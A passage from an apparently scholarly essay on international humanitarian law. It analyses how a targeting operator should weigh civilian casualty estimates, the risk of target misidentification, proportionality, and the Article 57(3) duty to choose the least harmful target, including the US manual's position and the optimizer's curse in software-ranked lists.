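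The American method covers some spreading hazards, such as floods and toxic plumes, but otherwise its casualty figure mainly covers people close to the target at the time of the attack. If the bridge also carried a nearby town's water main, the figure would stay the same, even though cutting the water supply could easily do more harm than the explosion. An attacker who knew about the pipe would have to take that harm into account.

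### Adding the chance of a mistaken target

The displayed figure's most important omission is the risk that the target has been misidentified. In a footnote, the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that misidentified targets cause most incidents of collateral damage, according to feedback from operations. The analyst must check that someone has identified the target and must stop if nobody has, but identifying it is mainly other people's job, and the estimate assumes they were right. The estimate excludes people at the target whom staff believe to be enemy personnel, and if the identification is wrong, those people are civilians. An estimate for the school in Minab under its old label would have left out the pupils inside.

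A simple formula puts these people back:

*H* = *I* + *qM*

*H* is the expected civilian harm, counted in people killed or injured. *I* is the expected number of incidental casualties if the listing is correct, which is usually the figure shown on the screen. *q* is the chance that the target is not military. *M* is the number of people at the target who would be civilians in that case.

The formula averages over two cases. If the identification is right, the expected harm is *I* civilians. If it is wrong, the attack also harms the *M* people at the target. A wrong identification has probability *q*, so it adds *qM* on average. This assumes that the attack would kill or injure everyone counted in *M*, and an analyst who expects some of them to escape unhurt should use a smaller number.

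Suppose the operator is waiting for new evidence about the warehouse while the screen still shows a casualty estimate for it. The operator can leave the minor crossing out of the comparison for now, because losing it would hurt the enemy much less.

| Target | Displayed figure (*I*) | Chance it is not military (*q*) | People who would then be civilians (*M*) | Added harm (*qM*) | Expected harm (*H*) |
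|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail station | 6 | 0.01 | 20 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Road bridge | 1 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Warehouse | 0.5 | 0.2 | 15 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Once the chance of a mistake is included, the warehouse's expected harm is almost three times that of the bridge, even though the warehouse has the lowest displayed casualty estimate, half that of the bridge. The warehouse stands away from other buildings, so almost all the risk falls on the 15 people inside, none of whom are included in the displayed estimate. The station's estimate changes little, because recent pictures leave little doubt about how the enemy uses it and most of the people at risk are ordinary passengers who are already included.

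The result depends heavily on *q*. The warehouse's expected harm would equal the bridge's only if *q* fell to just under 0.05. An operator who read a confidence score of 95% as a 5% chance of error would calculate an expected harm of 1.25 for the warehouse and think it almost equal to the bridge. But if the warehouse was one of the flags from the program described earlier, of which 48% were right, *q* would be 0.52 and the expected harm would be 8.3, which is worse than the station. The operator therefore needs a *q* that reflects how often such identifications are wrong in similar surroundings, after any human checks. Without records of this, *q* is a guess, and trying several values is more honest than settling on one.

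A low estimate doesn't make a doubtful target lawful. If a building has an even chance of being a home and one person is inside, *qM* is only 0.5, but an attacker with that much doubt should not attack it. The formula also leaves out damage to property, and it includes later effects only if someone adds them to *I*. If cutting the water main under the bridge would cause five more casualties, including them would raise the bridge's estimate to 6.2, the same as the station's.

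An average also hides the spread of possible outcomes. The station's figure of 6 might mean that an attack would hurt about six people on any night. It might also mean that an attack would hurt two people on nine nights out of ten and 42 on the tenth, when a late passenger train is standing at the platform. In the second case, a lookout who could report the train would prevent most of the expected harm.

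The estimate may also be consistently too low or too high. The analyst Larry Lewis told the trade publication Defense Daily that predicted and actual collateral damage differ, and that the Pentagon needs statistics on the difference to calibrate its tools. Defense Daily also reported that recalibration could correct systematic underestimates and remove false alarms about civilian casualties. Without those statistics, an operator can't tell whether a displayed estimate of 1 usually turns out to be 1 or 3, and choosing the lowest of several uncertain estimates adds another error.

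### The proportionality rule

Once there is an estimate, someone has to judge whether the attack would be proportionate. Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I classes disproportionate attacks as indiscriminate and therefore unlawful. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to refrain from launching it if it would be disproportionate. Under both articles, the attacker weighs the total expected civilian harm against the anticipated advantage.

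Harm to enemy soldiers is not weighed against the military advantage of an attack. That advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes such aims as weakening the enemy's resolve by bombing a town. Some states, including Spain in the manual quoted in *Proportionality and precautions in attack*, assess the advantage of an attack as a whole. This matters when a strike makes sense only as part of a larger operation.

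The rule does not set a number of civilian deaths that counts as "excessive". The threshold depends on the military advantage, so a large loss of civilian life may be lawful if the advantage is very great, while even a single expected death may be unlawful if it is slight. According to the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, the rule leaves commanders a fairly broad margin of judgement and relies on their common sense and good faith.

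The test does not replace the other precautions. If waiting until the last passenger train has left would cut the expected harm at the station from 6 to 2 without disadvantaging the attacker, the attacker has to wait, even if a commander could reasonably have accepted 6.

Each option must pass the proportionality test by itself. Suppose that destroying the station would delay the enemy's supplies for several days before a major battle. A commander might reasonably conclude that six expected casualties would not be excessive. If the enemy could reroute its trains within an hour, the same six casualties would be very hard to justify. Having the bridge as a safer option does not change either judgment, although another rule may still require the attacker to choose it. If every attack on the list would cause excessive harm, the least harmful of them is still unlawful.

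A low casualty estimate is not enough to justify striking the minor crossing. If losing it would delay only a few lorries for an hour, even one expected civilian death could be excessive. A screen that sorts targets by expected casualties might list the crossing first, even though it could be the one target where the expected harm is excessive.

### How far experts disagree

If the rule doesn't specify a number, it matters whether competent people apply it in roughly the same way. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested this with 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

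The participants read about two planned attacks, one on an enemy's main headquarters and one on a fairly small air base. They were told that there was no less harmful way to gain the same advantage. Participants who considered the target legitimate then said whether the attack was permissible only if it killed no civilians, almost regardless of how many it killed, or only up to a certain number of deaths, which they had to name. They could also decline to answer.

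The numbers people named appear in a fuller account in Hebrew, *Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019). The table shows the median answer, with the range of the middle half in brackets.

| Group | Deaths accepted for the headquarters | Deaths accepted for the air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50–500) | 50 (15–100) |
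| Officers | 50 (30–200) | 50 (20–100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10–100) | 40 (12–100) |

Even within the middle half of academics' answers, the highest number of deaths accepted for the headquarters was ten times the lowest. Some very large answers raised the officers' average for the headquarters to 11,448 deaths, compared with a median of 50.

The academics and officers did seem to understand the rule. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they accepted more deaths for the more valuable target. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (2024), an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics, also found that the experts' judgements responded to the relevant facts. Experts know which facts should raise or lower the number of deaths they accept, but they disagree on what that number should be.

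Answers varied more with nationality than with professional background. American academics and officers accepted more deaths than those from other countries and disagreed more among themselves. Lawyers and philosophers gave similar answers, as did officers with and without combat experience.

The legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer, responding to the study in the same Hebrew publication, points out that participants may have formed different ideas of how much military advantage the attacks would bring. Some of the apparent disagreement about the value of civilian lives may therefore reflect different estimates of a headquarters' military value. This criticism is fair, but officers in a real war also have to estimate the advantage, and their estimates may differ too. A more serious limitation is that the participants were answering a questionnaire, with no legal adviser, no colleagues to argue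 with and no responsibility for the result.

*In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical follow-up to the experiment, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance. It turns instead to virtue ethics, which bases guidance on how a person of good character would act. But in the Hebrew publication, Statman and colleagues warn against discarding the proportionality rule, because experts can still recognise harm that is plainly excessive. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a similar threshold, covering only attacks whose expected harm is "clearly" excessive.

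The law professor Amichai Cohen argues in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that, because nobody can agree on a number, the rule should focus on what the attacker does before the decision and on the investigation afterwards. In his longer response to the study, he adds that in the few cases where international courts have convicted people under the rule, the attackers had also failed to take precautions. On this view, the operator's most useful contribution is to find out who is in the station and when, and to record it, because others can judge how well this was done. Still, Cohen's approach cannot fully replace the judgement, because an attacker may take every precaution and still expect a great many deaths.

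### Whether numbers distort the judgement

American forces used to set a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a limit on expected civilian deaths beyond which a more senior commander had to approve an attack. It was reportedly zero in some operations and as high as 30 in others. An attack expected to kill fewer people than the limit could still be disproportionate and therefore unlawful, because the limit was meant only to determine who had to approve it. The Pentagon dropped the value from its doctrine in 2018.

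Critics of this kind of quantification, including Dorsey (2025) in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worry about how such numbers affect the people who use them. A limit of 30 deaths can make 20 look acceptable before anyone has asked what the attack would achieve, and staff whose estimate is well below the limit have less reason to look for ways to reduce the harm. Deaths also get more attention than displacement or lost livelihoods because they are easier to count. Software can make such figures look more precise than they are.

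Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended the cut-off values in Defense Daily. She called them "critical" because, without a number or something like it, commanders do not have to discuss how many civilian casualties they are prepared to accept. An army that drops the number may kill just as many civilians while discussing it less.

Vestner (2024), in *Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation through the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, expects software to make parts of the law more objective, including the proportionality rule, because programs need precise parameters and somebody has to turn qualitative legal judgements into quantities. Given how widely the experts disagreed, greater consistency has some appeal. But if a program achieved it by applying one exchange rate between lives and military advantage, somebody would have to choose that rate, and the experiment gives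 no reason to think that this person would choose well.

The same experiment gives some evidence on whether numbers sway people. Some participants had to judge an attack that would kill 30 civilians before giving their own limit. Seeing this figure shifted the answers of the academics and the public, an effect called anchoring, but Statman and colleagues found no such effect among the officers. That is mildly reassuring, but the officers were the smallest group and were divided among several conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The figure also appeared in a questionnaire rather than on a targeting screen, where people may assume that the system had good reasons for it.

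Numbers seem much better suited to estimating harm than to judging whether it is excessive. The number of people in the station at three in the morning is a matter of fact, so staff can estimate it, give a range and later find out how wrong they were. Whether six casualties are too many for a few days' delay is a question of value, and there is no set of correct answers against which anyone could test a program. An operator can use an estimate of 6.2 casualties if the screen explains where the figure comes from, but a score of "87% proportionate" presents somebody else's moral judgement as a measurement.

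Kremnitzer suggests another approach, in which the people deciding imagine that the enemy is planning the same attack on them, for a similar military advantage, and ask how many deaths among their own civilians they would accept as justified. For the station, the operator could picture a freight yard beside a platform in their own country. This doesn't give a number either, but it makes it harder to accept six casualties just because they fall below a limit.

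## The legal rule for choosing between targets of similar value

Even if attacks on the rail station and the road bridge would both be proportionate, the operator may not be free to choose between them. Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, the target selection rule, applies "when a choice is possible" between military objectives that offer "a similar military advantage". The attacker must then select the one where an attack is expected to cause "the least danger to civilian lives and to civilian objects".

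The legal scholar Adil Haque illustrates the rule with his Two Roads case in Just Security's *The Defense Department Stands Alone on Target Selection*. An enemy sends weapons from a base along Road A to a junction, then along Road B to the front. Destroying either road would keep the weapons from the front. Road A runs through a crowded city, and the attackers expect that destroying it would kill at least ten civilians. Road B runs through empty countryside, and they expect to kill nobody there. Haque assumes for the sake of argument that ten deaths would not be excessive for this advantage, so an attack on Road A passes the proportionality test. It still breaks the target selection rule, because the attackers could get the same result by destroying Road B without killing anyone.

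Unlike the proportionality rule, which compares harm with military advantage, the target selection rule compares the harm from attacks that offer roughly the same advantage. Nobody has to decide how many lives a military gain is worth, which should make the rule easier to apply consistently. Experts like those in the experiment by Statman and colleagues, who disagreed widely about how many deaths an advantage can justify, should all still choose Road B.

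The rule covers only the choice between different targets. A separate precaution, in Article 57(2)(a)(ii), covers how to attack a given target, including the weapon and the timing. The operator has to apply that precaution first. If attacking the station at three in the morning would spare most of the passengers, the fair comparison is between the bridge and the station at that hour. Using rush hour instead would overstate the harm of attacking the station, and in another case the same mistake could lead the operator to choose the wrong target.

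### What the words of the rule mean

A choice is not "possible" if only one target would give the attacker the advantage, or if the attacker cannot reach the others in time. A commander with plenty of missiles might say that there is no choice to make because the army will strike both the station and the bridge. That is right if the enemy could switch its supplies from rail to road within hours, so that only the loss of both would stop them. But if losing the bridge would be enough, attacking the station as well would add little military advantage, and under the proportionality rule the commander would have to justify the station's casualties by that small gain.

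Whether two advantages are "similar" depends on the attack's purpose. Attacking the bridge may work as well as attacking the station if the plan is to keep supplies from the front this week, but not if the plan is to destroy the station itself. Two Roads works as an example because the attackers want to stop the weapons and don't care which road they wreck. An operator therefore needs to know the purpose before applying the rule, and a ranked list might not include it.

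Scores for military value are a poor guide to whether two targets are interchangeable for a particular attack. The warehouse and the station might have the same score, one for the ammunition inside it and the other for the trains passing through, but destroying the warehouse would achieve none of what destroying the station would. The station and the bridge might have quite different scores and still be interchangeable for this attack.

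The Protocol does not specify how close two advantages must be to count as similar. One workable test is whether the difference would matter to the operation. Suppose, in a variation on Haque's case, that the enemy would need ten days to repair Road A and nine to repair Road B. If the attackers plan to take the junction within a week, the tenth day gives them no advantage, and they should choose Road B. But if a relief force will arrive on the tenth day, the extra day could matter a great deal.

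Hindsight should count no more under this rule than under the proportionality rule. An operator who makes all feasible checks and rejects the bridge because the enemy seems to have stopped using it does not break the rule, even if lorries turn out to have been crossing it at night.

The rule covers danger to civilians and their property, whichever side they are on, including the danger that the target itself turns out to be civilian. Danger to the attacker's own troops doesn't count when comparing the danger of each attack, but it may affect whether a choice is possible or whether the military advantages are similar.

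Article 57(3) mentions civilian lives and objects but not injuries, which the proportionality rule lists separately. Ignoring injuries would be odd, and the general duty to minimise incidental harm includes them anyway. The choice is harder when one attack would endanger more people and the other would destroy more homes, because the rule does not set out how to weigh lives against property. Most people would put lives first, but losing a water plant or grain store can also lead to deaths later.

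### Whether the rule binds states outside the Protocol

Sassòli and Quintin (2014), in *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare*, counted 173 states that were parties to the Protocol and therefore bound by Article 57(3). The United States, Israel, Turkey and Iran were not parties. For them, it matters whether the rule is also customary law, which forms when states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required.

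The ICRC holds that the rule is part of customary law. Its 2005 study of customary law lists it as Rule 21. Henckaerts reproduces the text in *Study on customary international humanitarian law*, and the wording is almost identical to the Protocol's. Haque points out that the military manuals of Australia, Canada, France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom recognise the rule, and that the ICRC found only one apparent instance of contrary practice, an American statement from 1991.

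The rule's history also gives it some support. The ICRC was proposing new law when it included the rule in draft rules in 1956. By the time it put the rule to the government experts preparing the Protocol, it could refer to "a practice generally accepted in military circles". Some delegates at the conference that adopted the Protocol wanted to delete the paragraph, but according to Sassòli and Quintin, this was because they thought the duty to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian casualties already covered the rule, not because they objected to it.

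Wartime practice is more mixed. During the Second World War, the Western Allies reportedly cut railway lines outside towns and villages in German-occupied countries. In Germany and Japan they bombed whole towns, so they evidently did not feel bound to make the same choice on enemy territory. Practice is also hard to interpret because observers can see which target an army attacked but usually not which alternatives it considered. Manuals are easier to find, but they show what states accept on paper rather than what their forces do.

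Sassòli and Quintin do not think the rule follows automatically from the principles of necessity and proportionality, so in their view it needs separate support in what states do and say. They find enough support to call the rule customary, at least for attacks on targets on land. The support is weaker at sea. The San Remo Manual, a leading manual on naval warfare, includes every other precaution in Article 57 but omits this one.

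### The American position

In December 1990, as war in the Gulf approached, the ICRC sent states that might take part a memorandum on the law. The United States answered by telegram on 11 January 1991 that the language of Article 57(3) was "not a part of customary law" and "not mandatory". It said an attacker could comply if possible, "subject to mission accomplishment and allowable risk", or could conclude that it was impossible to determine which target was less dangerous to civilians.

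Haque calls this a statement by the US Army. A reply to Haque, Just Security's *Let's Balance the Argument About the DOD Law of War Manual*, traces it to the State Department's digest of American legal practice and treats it as the view of the whole government. The reply also argues that Haque makes the American position more extreme than it is, because the ICRC's study took the telegram to mean only that the duty is not absolute. The reply seems right about the source of the statement, but the milder interpretation doesn't fit the telegram's first point, that the provision is not customary law at all. The Pentagon repeated that point in its *Law of War Manual* in 2015.

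The 2015 manual quoted Article 57(3) and added only that the United States did not consider it a requirement of customary law. Haque objects that, on this view, the law of target selection would let an attacker choose at random between two attacks that would achieve the same thing, even if one would kill more civilians.

The Pentagon revised the manual in December 2016. Under the new section 5.11.7, a commander who can choose between several military objectives to gain a particular advantage "shall" select the one expected to endanger civilians least, "provided that all other factors are equal". If the options involve different risks and benefits that could yield different military advantages, the commander need not choose the one least dangerous to civilians. The next subsection repeats that Article 57(3) does not necessarily reflect customary law. The legal scholar Sean Watts discussed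 the revision that month in Just Security's *The Updated DoD Law of War Manual*. A Pentagon official told him that it was a clarification, not a change in the Department's understanding of the law.

The manual gives the example of an attacker who wants to deny the enemy the use of a rail network, and who may be able to do so just as effectively by striking the lines away from inhabited areas as by striking a station near civilians. Military lawyers have long used this example in teaching. Watts writes that instructors used to tell American students that the Protocol would probably require an attack on the lines, but that under the American view the station remained a lawful target as long as the attack on it was lawful by itself. The commander had no legal duty even to investigate the lines, though policy might often recommend it.

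Under section 5.11.7, the commander must choose the lines if everything else is equal. Watts reads "equal" strictly and applies the section only when the options also match in risk to friendly forces, destruction caused, combat power used and opportunities given up. In the variation on Two Roads, the nine-day and ten-day repairs are similar but not equal. The Protocol would normally require the commander to choose Road B, but a strict reading of the manual would allow Road A for the extra day.

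Reactions to the revision differed. Haque (2017), in *Misdirected*, wrote that the 2016 updates had partly corrected some of the manual's most alarming errors. Another contributor to Just Security welcomed section 5.11.7 as an application of military necessity. The Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, limits military necessity to measures "indispensable" to securing the ends of the war. Killing ten people on Road A is not indispensable if an attack on Road B would achieve the same end. This contributor accepted that other factors will often be unequal, but thought the rule added little burden because American rules of engagement presumably already require forces to minimise civilian casualties when they have a choice.

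The US Department of Defense updated the manual again in July 2023. The main changes concerned the presumption that people and objects are protected and the duty to verify targets, so the 2016 wording on choosing between targets still seems to apply. According to the announcement, which also appears as Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*, the manual gives the Department's views, not necessarily those of the whole government. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine, with added material on reducing civilian harm and a chapter on AI, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon has not published the doctrine, so outsiders cannot check whether it requires staff to compare alternative targets.

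Watts suggests that one could argue the United States is exempt even if the rule is customary, because a state that consistently objects to a customary rule while it is forming may not be bound by it. The argument is weakest on consistency, since Sassòli and Quintin note that American military manuals have included the rule at some times and American officials have denied its customary status at others.

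In a coalition, a British and an American officer could be choosing from the same list under different rules. The British officer has to follow the Protocol, because the United Kingdom has ratified it, and cannot adopt the American reading just because an ally uses it. The difference may not matter for the station and the bridge if destroying the bridge would delay supplies just as long, with no greater risk or expense to the attacker.

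### How often options are really equal

Watts doubts that equal options arise often enough to justify a rule. Attacking several railway lines instead of one station might take more flights, ammunition and reconnaissance, expose crews to more enemy fire and do less thorough damage. In that case, even a party to the Protocol might conclude that the advantages were not similar. Watts fears that armies would have to collect and analyse a great deal of intelligence for situations that would "rarely, if ever, arise in combat".

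This objection is stronger against the American wording than against the Protocol's. Two attacks are almost never equal, and if one additional flight is enough to release the commander from the rule, section 5.11.7 will seldom apply. The Protocol's word, "similar", covers many more pairs of targets. A difference between the attacks ought to matter when it is large enough to affect the operation or to put crews in appreciably more danger. In another article for Just Security, Haque criticises the 2015 manual for calling a precaution unfeasible whenever it would add any risk to the mission or to the attacker's own forces, as if "feasible" meant "risk-free". A strict reading of "equal" could bring the same idea back into the choice between targets.

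Haque has three arguments for a binding rule. The first is that the manual already required commanders to choose a less harmful weapon when it offered the same or a greater military advantage, and it made no sense to require this for weapons but not for targets. The 2016 revision largely answers that argument, since the manual now has a similar requirement for both. The second is that it is backwards to forbid killing civilians for too small an advantage while allowing an attacker to kill them for an advantage it could gain without killing them. The third is that the manual accepts the principle of humanity, which forbids suffering unnecessary for a legitimate military purpose.

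The second and third arguments still count against a strict reading of "equal". If it is wrong to kill ten people for nothing, it hardly becomes acceptable because the attack on Road A needs slightly less fuel. Watts could fairly reply that commanders need a clear rule and that "similar" is vague. But "all other factors" is not very clear either, because somebody still has to decide which factors count.

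Technology may also narrow some of the differences that Watts lists. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki's point that the law cannot strictly demand that soldiers sacrifice their lives to protect civilians, but an army can expose a machine to destruction. If air defences protect the bridge but not the station, the added danger to a flight crew may be a good reason to treat the two options as different. That reason may carry less weight if the army would send a drone, because it would risk losing only the aircraft.

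### How far the search for alternatives must go

Watts also objects to the work of finding alternatives. Under the 2015 manual, a commander who had reasonably established that an attack was lawful did not have to look for other targets. The 2016 text seems to require the commander to make sure that no other target would offer the same advantage with less danger to civilians. In a complicated battle the possible alternatives are almost endless, and Watts sees no identifiable limit to the search. Commanders and their subordinates might then worry about war crimes charges or prosecution under American military law for failing to think of an alternative.

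The two objections partly weaken each other. If equal options are as rare as Watts believes, staff can discard most alternatives after a quick look, because they plainly differ in what an attack would require or in its effects. The search takes long only when many targets would serve the purpose about equally well, and then it is also more likely to spare someone.

The law limits this search, though not precisely. The Protocol requires feasible precautions, and Wolf's test for verification, which weighs the benefit to civilians against the military burden, seems to suit this search too. If attacking the best target found so far would endanger hardly anyone, there is little reason to keep looking. Another hour's work is a small burden, however, when that attack would probably kill several people and can wait until tomorrow. A commander can also define the search beforehand, for instance by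 limiting it to targets on the same supply route that the army could attack by the following night. Staff then know when they have finished, and anyone who disagrees with the limit can say so before the attack.

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, does not make a breach of Article 57(3) a crime, as Watts himself notes. An attacker who chose Road A could not face trial at that court merely for failing to choose Road B. But a state that has accepted the rule is still responsible for breaking it, and its own military law may punish the people involved.

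### Whether the operator must look beyond the list

Article 57(3) applies when a choice is possible, and an army can also consider targets that are not on the machine's list. The four suggestions in the invented case include a rail station in a town but not the track leading to it. The railway example in the American manual raises the question of whether the army could instead cut the line a few kilometres outside the town.

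No one can reasonably expect an operator to search a whole country for targets the system missed. The duty belongs to the attacking side as a whole, and much of it falls on the commander who defines the purpose of the attack and the staff who decide what the software searches for. But the operator should ask for alternatives when there is a specific reason to think they exist, as there is with the railway line. An operator who lacks the authority to add a target can send the question to someone who has it.

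Sassòli and Quintin's discussion suggests that the duty grows when software can produce alternatives in seconds. They argue that because drones give armies more means of obtaining precise information, the law can expect more of those armies, and that computer simulation of attacks is making the target selection rule easier to follow. If a headquarters can get ten more candidates by pressing a button, it can hardly call the search too burdensome. Switching the function off would not excuse it, since using the function would still be practicable.

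After software suggests a target, somebody still has to verify that it is a military objective, estimate the danger to civilians and judge whether the advantage is similar. If the software suggests 50 stretches of track and each takes an analyst an hour to check, checking them all takes 50 hours of analysts' time. Hurrying through them could be worse for civilians than examining four properly. Additional suggestions therefore extend the army's duty only as far as it can check them, and the most useful software would help with the checking too.

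Jensen is more optimistic. His article is mainly about autonomous weapons, and he argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis but don't require a human to perform it. He accepts that a choice under Article 57(3) inherently requires judgement, so a state would have to test whether an autonomous weapon could make it correctly before using one. But he thinks the rule "strongly" supports having autonomous systems on the battlefield. Linked sensors and programs could help commanders identify which targets are least dangerous to civilians, and uncrewed systems could stay over an area for longer and gather more information before anyone decides.

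Jensen states openly that the argument depends on the systems living up to expectations. The article bases those expectations on other scholars' forecasts about machine learning and endurance, and presents no test in which a system helped people choose less harmful targets. Whether a system helps also depends on what it compares. A drone that watches the bridge all night may record when lorries cross it and when families do, which would help the operator. But if a program used the recording only to update the bridge's military value, the operator would be no better able to apply Article 57(3).

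In the invented case, the operator can ask for stretches of track outside the town where a cut would delay the trains for about as long as losing the station would, and ask who lives or works near each one. If a stretch passes the same checks as the other targets, the operator includes it in the comparison alongside the bridge, even though the software never suggested it.

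## Comparing options when the estimates are uncertain

### Working the case to a decision

The operator has an expected harm for each target that accounts for the chance of mistaken identification. To complete the comparison, suppose that losing either the rail station or the road bridge would delay the enemy's supplies by six days. The minor crossing carries only a few light lorries, but staff have learned that these lorries bring fuses for the shells at the front. Losing the crossing would delay the enemy by three days.

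The operator first removes any target the army may not attack. This rules out the warehouse, because nobody has yet supplied recent evidence of what is inside. The operator then removes any attack whose expected harm would be excessive. Suppose a major battle is a week away, and the commander reasonably considers six expected casualties at the station not excessive for a six-day delay. The station then stays on the list, as do the bridge and the crossing, which have fewer expected casualties.

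The bridge's figure of 1.2 counts only people hurt in the attack, so the effect on the town of losing the bridge needs a separate check. Most experts at an ICRC meeting on proportionality thought an attacker must consider whether civilians use a bridge to reach work or vital goods, and whether they have another route. In 2013, trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal found that destroying the Old Bridge in Mostar was disproportionate, although the bridge was a military objective, partly because the destruction cut residents off from food and medicine. The appeal judges entered no conviction for the bridge and did not discuss whether the attack was disproportionate. In the invented case, the town's ambulances and food vans can use the minor crossing, so the figure stays at 1.2.

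Next, the operator groups targets that offer a similar advantage, and within each group chooses the one with the lowest expected harm.

| Target | May the army attack it? | Expected harm | Delay to supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Not verified | 3.5 | Not compared | Out until verified |
| Rail station | Yes | 6.2 | Six days | Rejected in favour of the bridge |
| Road bridge | Yes | 1.2 | Six days | Chosen |
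| Minor crossing | Yes | 0.2 | Three days | Chosen only if three days are enough |

The estimate that attacking the bridge would do less harm than attacking the station is fairly secure. The bridge's expected harm would reach the station's 6.2 only if the chance that it is not a military objective rose from 2% to 52%, and with that much doubt it would already have failed the first check. Attacking the station at a quieter hour might lower its expected harm to 2.2, which is much closer to the bridge's but still higher.

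The crossing is a harder case. Under the Protocol's "similar" standard, the answer depends on how much delay the army needs. If it needs the full six days, three days is not a similar advantage, and the operator may choose the bridge. If the army's own reinforcements will arrive in two days, the extra delay adds no advantage, and the operator must choose the crossing. On a strict reading of the American manual's "equal", half the delay is not an equal advantage, so the manual never requires the operator to choose the crossing.

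Someone who set both texts aside and asked only what was right would compare the extra harm with the extra advantage. Attacking the bridge instead of the crossing adds one expected casualty and gains three days, so whether it is right depends on how much those three days matter. Attacking the station instead of the bridge adds five expected casualties and gains nothing, so it is plainly wrong.

This moral reading avoids an awkward feature of the Protocol. Article 57(3) requires an attacker to compare the harm only when the military advantages are similar. When they aren't, only the other rules restrain the attacker. If the bridge's figure were 5 instead of 1.2, gaining those three extra days would mean almost five more casualties than attacking the crossing, and Article 57(3) would still not require the attacker to choose the crossing. But under the moral reading, somebody must decide how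 many casualties a day's delay is worth, and experts disagree widely about such questions. A commander can still use it to check a choice that the Protocol permits.

### Why a low figure cannot rescue a doubtful target

Article 57(3) covers only a choice between military objectives. It therefore doesn't direct anyone towards an empty school at night, even though the school would appear near the top of a list of every building in the area sorted by expected casualties, fewest first.

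Proportionality also comes before the comparison. *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (Schmitt and Schauss, 2019) explains that the duty to choose a less harmful target concerns harm that is not excessive but still avoidable.

When the doubt is about what the target is, they do think an attacker may accept more uncertainty for a more valuable target. They weigh the value of the intended effect, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, against the harm of a misidentification, multiplied by its probability. They offer this as a way of thinking rather than as arithmetic. Even so, someone could use it to argue for attacking the warehouse now, because an ammunition store is valuable and only 15 people would be at risk.

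Two of their own conditions count against that. They accept that enough doubt rules out an attack. They also hold that even when doubt is low enough to permit one, the attacker must use every feasible means of verification while more than speculative doubt remains. For the warehouse, that includes the evidence the operator has already asked for.

Haque sets a firmer minimum, though he writes about people rather than buildings. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise his view, the evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that they are protected, and it must be strong enough to justify holding any belief at all. Above that minimum, the certainty he requires rises quickly as the target's military value falls, because he thinks killing an innocent person is worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. A similar minimum for buildings would be useful in practice because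 nobody could get round it by giving the target a higher value.

### Why the lowest estimate is usually too low

The operator has also asked for stretches of railway track outside the town. Suppose the software finds five. Each passes the legal checks, and cutting any one of them would stop the trains for six days. Each also runs past a hamlet and has a true expected harm of 4, but the operator sees only estimates.

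Suppose also that the estimates are right on average, with independent random errors that follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The errors have a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 2 of the true figure. The lowest of five such estimates is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true figure, at about 1.7 (4 − 1.16 × 2). The operator picks that stretch expecting fewer than two casualties, when the true figure is four.

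The five estimates were made carefully and honestly, and each one alone is as likely to be too high as too low. But an estimate that happens to be too low is more likely to be the lowest of the five, so the lowest estimate tends to be too low. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. The paper deals with people who seek the highest value, so the estimate they choose tends to be too high. In its simplest example, three options are each worth exactly zero and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of one. The best-looking option then appears to be worth 0.85 on average.

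In Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, Daniel Feiler, who studies inflated expectations, gives an everyday example. A manager estimates demand for five possible products, with estimates ranging from 35,000 to 58,000 units, and launches the one with the highest estimate. That may well be the right product, but planning to sell 58,000 units is probably too optimistic.

The effect grows as the list gets longer. In the table, every stretch of track has a true harm of 4. The last column gives the chance that at least one stretch will appear safer than the bridge, assuming the bridge's 1.2 is exact.

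| Stretches compared | Average of the lowest estimate | Chance that one looks safer than the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 8% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 22% |
| 5 | 1.7 | 34% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 57% |
| 30 | about 0 | 92% |

With 30 stretches, the operator would almost certainly find one that seemed less harmful than the bridge, and would then attack a target that was actually more than three times as harmful. (The last row is only approximate, because a real estimate can't fall below zero.) Unless somebody estimates the harm carefully, a longer list mainly gives the operator more chances to pick a target whose harm has been underestimated.

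Real options usually differ in value, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) consider three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the gap between neighbours equals one standard deviation of the error, people who trust the estimates choose the best option 73% of the time and overrate their choice by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. The original paper gave this average as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. When the gap is three standard deviations, people choose the best option 98% of the time and the overrating almost disappears.

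We can use the same reasoning to judge how far to trust the choice between the bridge and the station. If their true figures are 1.2 and 6.2 and both estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 2, the bridge will have the lower estimate about 96% of the time. If attacking at a quieter hour lowers the station's true figure to 2.2, the percentage falls to about 64%.

Errors shared by all the estimates have a different effect. If staff used the same outdated population table for all five hamlets, every estimate might be too low by about the same amount. The order would not change, but the operator would still underestimate the harm, regardless of the number of options.

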